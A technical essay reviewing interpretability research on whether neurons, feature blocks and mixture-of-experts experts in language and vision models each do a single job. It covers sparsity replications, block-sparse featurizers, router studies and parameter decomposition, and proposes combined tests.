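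The sparsity result came from a single model, which led inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, to test 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense and six were mixture-of-experts models. The group fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them:

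| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.33 million. Even in the largest of these models, the share needed was much bigger than the 7.8% in the Goodfire experiment.

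Part of that gap arises because Goodfire did not remove any neurons from its model's shared expert, which processes every token. inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when those are included. (This fits a shared expert with 512 neurons, since 832 out of 4,608 is 18%.) When the group ranked all the neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could also be removed, the model needed 12%. The model is therefore still sparser than the dense ones, but less so than the original figure suggests.

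The rising number is harder to interpret. A larger model makes better predictions and may use more knowledge on each token, even if every neuron still does one job. The test is also stricter for larger models because their loss starts lower. A 2.9% limit allows the loss to rise by 0.087 when it starts at 3, but only by 0.058 when it starts at 2. The replication therefore shows that there is more to explain in a larger model, not that its neurons are more polysemantic.

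The router in a mixture-of-experts model can make neurons look selective by sorting the tokens they receive. If it sent only numbers to one expert, every neuron there would appear to specialise in numbers. In its replication, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons' strongest activations fell on unusually few distinct tokens, but only when the group measured them on the tokens that the router sent. In two models, grouping the tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting of tokens. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where routing depends much less on token identity, so the same explanation may not apply.

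The choice of text could matter just as much. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which documents Goodfire had used and proposed some more difficult ones:

- randomly generated puzzles whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt
- strings of random words
- rare tokens and sequences that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that receive special emphasis in later training
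- jailbreaks and malicious requests

These were chosen because people want interpretability to warn them about behaviour they have not seen before. A usually inactive neuron could become important on unfamiliar inputs, and a description based on ordinary text would not cover that. This is a more serious version of the problem with BERT, where a neuron's apparent meaning changed from one dataset to another.

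Researchers could test whether weak activations matter by removing them, then measuring particular abilities on these unusual texts as well as average loss on ordinary ones. If reasoning, recall of rare facts and responses to jailbreaks held up about as well as ordinary prediction, ignoring the weak activations would be reasonable. If some abilities got much worse while average loss barely changed, the descriptions would be leaving out activity that those abilities depend on.

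### How much of the model this explains

According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier.

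Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are answers to different questions, so they don't contradict each other. A person could know what each neuron represents and still not know how the model plans an answer or why it refuses a request, because that depends on how thousands of neurons interact. The circuits Arora and colleagues found needed only about 200 neurons, but each explained one narrow choice, such as between "is" and "are". Reproducing nearly all of the largest Gemma 3 model's predictions takes about 286,000 neurons per token.

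Cammarata accepts some of this. According to *Media Monitor*, he says that people have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Combinations matter a great deal in some networks. In the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied, no grouping of individual units separated two tasks, but subspaces separated them fairly well. Tigges and colleagues say this is one way their view could have failed, because the meaningful units might have turned out to be clusters or directions.

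Single-neuron tests cannot decide this, because errors that are harmless in one neuron may be harmful when they occur in all of them at once. A decisive experiment would replace every neuron in a model with a simulation based only on its written description, and measure how much of the model's performance remained. Bushnaq's method of scoring autoencoders would suit this well, since it measures how much training compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well. If the simulated model matched one trained with, say, half the original compute, Hilton's estimate would look far too low for that model. If it matched one trained with a thousandth of the compute, the descriptions would still miss most of what the original model had learned.

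Even if the descriptions score well, people may still be unable to use them to predict what a model will do. testingthewaters suggests checking whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour better than they could from reading the prompt. A researcher could give one group the prompt alone and another group the prompt with descriptions of the most active neurons, then ask both to predict the response. The descriptions would have to improve predictions on prompts where the model does something unexpected, since the prompt is enough on most others.

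## Can these measures show that a whole block is monosemantic?

Even good evidence that individual neurons have one job would not show that larger components do. A neuron passes on a single number for each input, so later layers can respond only to its size and sign. A block of 100 neurons passes on 100 numbers, which later layers can combine in different ways for different purposes. Such a block may interact little with the rest of the network and still do several unrelated things. Most of the measures described so far are better at detecting how separate a block is than how many jobs it does.

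### Two features that never occur together

Suppose a block has two coordinates. The first, a, is 1 on Korean text and 0 otherwise. The second, b, is 1 on chess notation and 0 otherwise. Each feature is present on 1% of tokens, and the two never occur together. This block has two features, but it can pass three of the usual tests:

- **Sparsity:** The block is active on only 2% of tokens.
- **Interaction:** On Korean text, b is already 0, so removing it changes nothing, whether or not a is present. The same is true of a on chess notation. The measured interaction between a and b is therefore exactly 0.
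- **Ablation:** A researcher tests the model on Korean, French, arithmetic and computer code. Removing the block lowers accuracy on Korean from 90% to 55% and leaves the other three tasks unharmed.

An interaction of 0 is even less informative for this block than for the earlier ReLU neuron that added its two inputs, because this block never receives both inputs at once.

Measuring how similar a block's inputs are to each other might reveal that the block handles unrelated kinds of text, such as Korean and chess. If half the inputs are Korean and half are about chess, with a similarity of 0.9 between texts of the same kind and 0.1 between texts of different kinds, the average over all pairs is about 0.5. But if the dataset contained no chess, the average would be 0.9 and the block would wrongly appear monosemantic.

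A task that uses chess notation would expose the second feature, but only if the researcher thinks to test chess. A more general method is to remove the block, run the model on a large and varied corpus, and list the tokens whose loss rises. Many of those tokens would be in chess notation.

The researcher could also set a and b to 1 on the same token, which never happens naturally. If Korean words and chess moves both become more likely, the block can carry two signals at once. If the output becomes incoherent instead, the two features interact, and the earlier value was 0 only because no input contained both.

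Finally, the researcher could try to split the block. Removing a alone would harm only Korean, and removing b alone would harm only chess. The block would then fail the criterion that a monosemantic component should not divide into smaller ones. In a real network the two features probably wouldn't line up with the block's coordinates, so the researcher would have to search for the right directions, as Saha and colleagues did.

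### One feature in two dimensions

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a position on a circle, with each day 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees further round than the one before:

| Day | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
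| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Testing one direction at a time would give misleading results. The value of x is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, and also for Wednesday and Saturday, so x seems to respond to arbitrary pairs of days. The two coordinates also interact. A later neuron that computes ReLU(0.62x + 0.78y − 0.8) outputs about 0.2 on Tuesday and 0 on every other day. Setting either coordinate to 0 reduces the Tuesday output to 0, so the interaction is about 0.2. A researcher could easily conclude that x and y are two polysemantic components, when together they represent one feature.

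The block for days of the week could also be described as having seven features that never occur together, just as the block for Korean and chess has two. The case for treating the days as one feature is strongest if the model uses their arrangement. Rotating the vector by 51.4 degrees should then move every answer on by one day, and rotating it three times as far should give the answers to questions about "three days later". No rotation would have a comparable effect on Korean and chess. If the model only looks up each day separately, the description with seven features is just as good.

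Activating two values at once also helps distinguish the two blocks. The vectors for Monday and Wednesday add up to (0.78, 0.97), which points towards Tuesday. If the block represents a single position on a circle, the model should behave as if the day were Tuesday. In the Korean-and-chess block, the same kind of intervention could produce the Korean and chess effects together.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

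In 2026, Goodfire researchers developed block-sparse featurizers to find features with several dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), the technical paper on the method, assumes that each activation vector is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional regions. An encoder turns the vector into many small groups of numbers. The method keeps the groups with the greatest length and sets the rest to zero. For example, the groups (0.1, 0.2, 0.1), (2, −1, 2) and (0, 0.5, 0) have lengths of about 0.24, 3 and 0.5. If the method keeps one group, it keeps (2, −1, 2), including the negative number. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is similar to the special case in which each group has one number.

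Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe a real case that resembles the days of the week. They showed the image classifier InceptionV1 pictures of curves at different angles. Single neurons and autoencoder latents each responded to a limited range of angles, while one block tracked the angle smoothly around the full circle. The block also contained signals that repeat every 180 degrees, which explains why some of the network's neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. All these signals depend on one angle, which is a good reason to treat the block as a single feature.

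In DINOv3, an image model, one block tracked position along an arch, from base to top. In an image generator, moving within another block produced pretzels of different shapes. Fel and colleagues allowed each block 16 dimensions, but blocks rarely used more than about four. They conclude that most concepts in these models have between two and four dimensions.

This conclusion depends on each block representing one concept, which the method assumes but doesn't test. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a block's length indicates the presence of one feature only because the method selects all of the block's coordinates together. But the method would also select a and b together in the Korean-and-chess block. Each token would need only one active block whether the two features shared a block or had one each,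 so limiting the number of active blocks doesn't favor separating them. Counting dimensions doesn't help either, since two equally strong unrelated features use two dimensions, as a circle does.

Blocks can also be too narrow. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) introduces a selection rule that significantly reduces feature splitting. It also proposes blocks of different sizes, which might leave less spare room for a second feature.

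### What experts specialise in

An expert in a mixture-of-experts model is a much larger block. For each token, the router multiplies the residual-stream vector x by a matrix to get one score per expert. It converts the scores into positive weights g that add up to 1, and selects the experts with the largest weights. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. OLMoE-1B-7B selects 8 of its 64 experts in each layer, and gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32, so in both models the average expert processes 12.5% of tokens. Few features are that common, which is already a reason to doubt that a typical expert represents just one.

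Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) nevertheless argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts and found that single neurons in experts usually detected a concept better than single neurons in dense models did. But they tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, and inneratom-ai's comparison with k-means showed that sorting tokens can by itself make neurons look selective.

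Herbst and colleagues then tested whole experts. A language model described each expert based on the 20 passages where the expert's output was largest. Another model used the description to distinguish 10 passages that activated the expert from 10 that activated other experts. The F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts.

For 30 experts in OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues also used the descriptions to generate new sentences with a predicted effect. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, one expert should be active on "the" and make "room" more likely. The described expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out in 80% of cases. That control adds little, because the router leaves out 56 of the 64 experts on every token, so we would expect about 87.5% by chance. And since every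 sentence came from the expert's own description, an expert with a second function would still pass. Herbst and colleagues claim only that experts are close enough to monosemantic for such descriptions to be useful.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that experts usually specialise in several unrelated things. Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so some topics must share. They give two reasons why unrelated topics might end up together:

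- Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference.
- Training usually includes a penalty for using experts unevenly. A small batch of text covers only a few broad subjects, so the penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts.

If the interference argument is right, training actively favours blocks like the one for Korean and chess.

To test whether each expert has one coherent subject, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 autoencoder latents that most affected whether the router selected that expert. They sorted descriptions of the latents into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's latents fell into. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 should fall into one cluster, while 20 latents assigned at random would fall into about 16.6. The average was 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last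 layer of OLMoE. Experts' inputs are therefore more coherent than they would be by chance, but far less coherent than they would be if each expert had a single subject.

The number 11 is not a reliable count of jobs, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, and the number would change with 20 clusters or 200. The latents also show why the router selects an expert, not what the expert does with the token. Like the "John" neuron, an expert might treat unrelated inputs in the same way, and Lasy and colleagues leave this possibility open. But a single operation is harder to imagine for some of their examples, such as an expert that is active on both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

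They also used the latents to write longer descriptions of each expert, which listed its separate topics. Another model then had to pick out 15 passages on which the expert was active from among 100. These were the average F1 scores:

| Basis of the description or prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that affect routing (Lasy and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages with the largest expert outputs (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
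| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Herbst and colleagues' method scored much lower in the new test than in their own, partly because their test was easier. Answering "active" every time gives an F1 of 0.67 when half of the passages are positive, but only 0.26 when 15% are. The new test also included ordinary activations, not just the strongest ones. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, descriptions based on the largest outputs were so narrow that they scored 0. Descriptions of single neurons have the same problem, but it is worse for a block, which has more capacity for other functions.

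Lasy and colleagues' descriptions are more accurate but still miss a lot. In one version of the experiment on gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of the passages that the model marked as active were actually active, and it missed about a third of the active passages.

Other studies have found experts that seem to handle a particular language, or whose removal stops a model from refusing requests. Lasy and colleagues reply that these results show that an expert contributes to a function, but not that it has no other functions. For example, an expert that seems to handle Spanish might mostly process other text.

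*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that experts in toy models were more monosemantic than dense networks trained on the same artificial data. This is compatible with the results on routing, because each feature may have its own neuron within an expert even if the router sends that expert unrelated features.

### Modules that compete

A different kind of training might give experts related jobs if ordinary training does not. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of 512 neurons in an image classifier into four modules. For each image, the network keeps the output of the module with the strongest activity (the length of its activation vector) and sets the others to zero. They added two terms to the loss, neither of which uses the class labels. One rewards one module being clearly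 the strongest on each image, and the other rewards equal use of the modules across images.

Specialisation can be scored by the mutual information between an image's class and the winning module, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The score is 0 if every class uses the modules in the same proportions. With four modules that win equally often, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39, reached when all images in a class go to the same module. In one experiment on a dataset with 100 classes, the score was 0.65 after competitive training and 0.04 in an ordinary network. Competitive training lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

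Even modules with a perfect score would not be monosemantic, because each of the four would still handle about 25 classes. The score also doesn't depend on which classes share a module, so a module for dogs and lorries would score as well as one for dogs and wolves. Rossigneux and Haroun checked the groupings separately and found that classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

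They also removed each module and measured the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on the classes that used it most and on all other classes:

| Network | Layer | Module's own classes | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Competitive | Third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |

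In the second layer, competition raised mutual information about 18-fold but barely changed the difference in damage between a module's own classes and the others. Without the ordinary network for comparison, a difference of 11 points would have looked like good evidence of specialisation. Competition did reduce the damage to other classes by about half, and its effect was much clearer in the third layer.

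Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version in which the modules competed but all stayed active. Which module was most active still strongly indicated the class, but the network performed poorly when it had to rely on that module alone. A strong link between the class and which module is most active is therefore weak evidence that the module can do the task by itself.

### Testing whether a block divides

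Goodfire's method for breaking up a model's parameters, VPD, is the closest existing approach to a systematic test of whether a component divides. Its predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), proposed defining features in terms of mechanisms, partly to deal with features that have several dimensions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

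W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part, or subcomponent, measures how far its input lies along the direction v and outputs u scaled by that amount. A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for each token. Training lowers these estimates as far as possible, but the model's output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the unnecessary subcomponents is wholly or partly removed. There are too many combinations to test, so training tries some at random and uses a search program to find others that change the output most.

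Removing subcomponents in different combinations reveals dependencies that removing them all together would miss. If two subcomponents have opposite effects that cancel out, removing both does no harm but removing only one does, so VPD counts both as necessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues encountered a real version of the two-feature problem. Some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their activation was positive or negative. To see how a merger can happen, suppose one subcomponent reads Korean along v₁, another reads chess along v₂, and both write u. Their sum is

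uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which has the form of a single subcomponent. If Korean and chess never occur together, one subcomponent is necessary on each relevant token whether or not the two are merged. A penalty on the number of necessary subcomponents therefore gives no reason to separate them.

Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty that rises slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use. In simplified form, the penalty for a subcomponent that is necessary on n tokens in a batch is n log₂(1 + n). If Korean and chess each appear on 100 tokens in a batch of 10,000, the penalty is now lower for two separate subcomponents (2 × 100 × log₂ 101, or about 1,332) than for a merged one (200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530).

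By itself, this penalty would also favour cutting the circle of days into seven subcomponents, but the removal requirement prevents that. On a Monday input, a subcomponent that reads the direction for Tuesday would still read 0.62, so removing it would change the output. The chess subcomponent reads 0 on Korean text, so it can be removed there without changing the output. Together, the penalty and the removal requirement give a principled reason to divide the chess block but not the days block.

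It also seems to work in practice. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it used about the same number each time, whereas transcoders used more latents as their dictionaries grew.

However, VPD doesn't directly identify blocks with several dimensions. Each subcomponent reads only one direction, so the circle of days would need two subcomponents, and a separate clustering step would have to join them. That step groups subcomponents that are necessary on the same tokens, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully.

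The evidence so far comes from a small language model with 67 million parameters. Its decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 were necessary on an average token. The decomposition withstood a short search for damaging ways to remove supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, but a longer search found some that changed the output drastically. Some subcomponents still look polysemantic, such as one that is active on women's names and in scientific text.

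An example from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows why removing all the other subcomponents at once is too easy a test. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and six subcomponents alone give it 0.895. But when the search program could choose which of the others to switch back on, and how strongly, the probability fell below 0.0005, so the six are sufficient only in the artificial setting where nothing else is active. With a larger set of 150 subcomponents, the probability under the same test was 0.443.

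Tests based on separate use also cannot divide features that are always used together. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant expected the method to struggle with circuits that are all active on every token, or that are always active together. If Korean and chess always appeared on the same tokens, a researcher would have to construct unusual inputs to separate them.

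### Whether agreement between proxies is enough

A defender of the existing measures could reply that no single proxy has to be conclusive. If several independent tests indicate that a block is monosemantic, the probability that it is should rise, even though each test can be wrong.

Passing several independent tests can be much stronger evidence that a block is monosemantic than passing one. Suppose that one block in five is monosemantic, and that 90% of monosemantic blocks pass each test, compared with 30% of the others. Passing one test multiplies the odds that a block is monosemantic by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Passing three independent tests multiplies them by 27, which raises the probability from 20% to 87%.

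But the extra tests help only if they fail for different reasons. If polysemantic blocks that pass one test are as likely as monosemantic ones to pass the other two, the extra tests add nothing, and the probability that a block is monosemantic rises only to 43%. The tests for low activity and low interaction do fail for the same reason. Two unrelated features that are each present on 1% of tokens would occur together on only about one token in 10,000, so their rarity alone makes a block look sparse and leaves little chance to observe an interaction. Herbst and colleagues combined descriptions with an experiment on their effects, but the sentences in the experiment came from the descriptions, so the experiment would also miss any job that the descriptions missed.

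Researchers could measure how independent the tests are by running them on artificial blocks, each made by merging two known features. If many of these blocks pass all the tests, agreement between the tests is weak evidence that a block is monosemantic.

### A combined test

A more convincing test would add steps that can fail where the usual proxies succeed:

| Step | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
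| Remove the block on a broad range of inputs and list every kind of token that gets worse | A common second job that the chosen tasks don't cover |
| Remove only the block's weak activations | A second job at low strength |
| Repeat the measurements on random blocks of the same size, and on an untrained network | A score that almost any block would get |
| Force combinations of activity inside the block, and change other components at the same time | An interaction that looks like zero only because the inputs never meet, or a job hidden by a backup |
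| Search for a split in which each part affects different behaviour | Two jobs in separable parts of the block |

The range of inputs limits all the other steps. A researcher needs about three million tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing one example of a feature that is present on one token in a million, and many more to recognise a pattern. The inputs should also include unusual material such as jailbreaks, as testingthewaters proposed for neurons.

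Random blocks should match the real one in both size and firing rate, because removing a block that is active more often usually does more damage. The comparison with an untrained network matters most for tests of input similarity, where structure in the data can look like something the model learned.

Forced combinations need more care because, if setting a and b to 1 together ruins the output, the cause may be the unusual size of the combined vector. A researcher could keep the vector's length within its normal range and try several strengths. If Korean and chess both become more likely at ordinary strengths, the result is much harder to dismiss as an effect of vector size.

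Trying to split the block is the most direct test, but failing to find a split is informative only if the search is good enough. The artificial blocks made from known features would also help test the search. If it separates nearly all of them on new data but cannot separate the block in question, that is substantial evidence that the block does one job. The search should also leave genuine multidimensional features intact. For example, it should find no split in the curve block in InceptionV1, or only parts that depend on the same angle.

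Passing every step would support only the claim that the block has one job at a stated granularity and on the inputs tested. None of the studies of experts or competing modules tried to split their blocks. VPD comes closest because its training both removes components jointly and favors dividing them, but it builds components up from small parts. Testing a given expert would require grouping the subcomponents inside it and checking whether the groups have separate effects.
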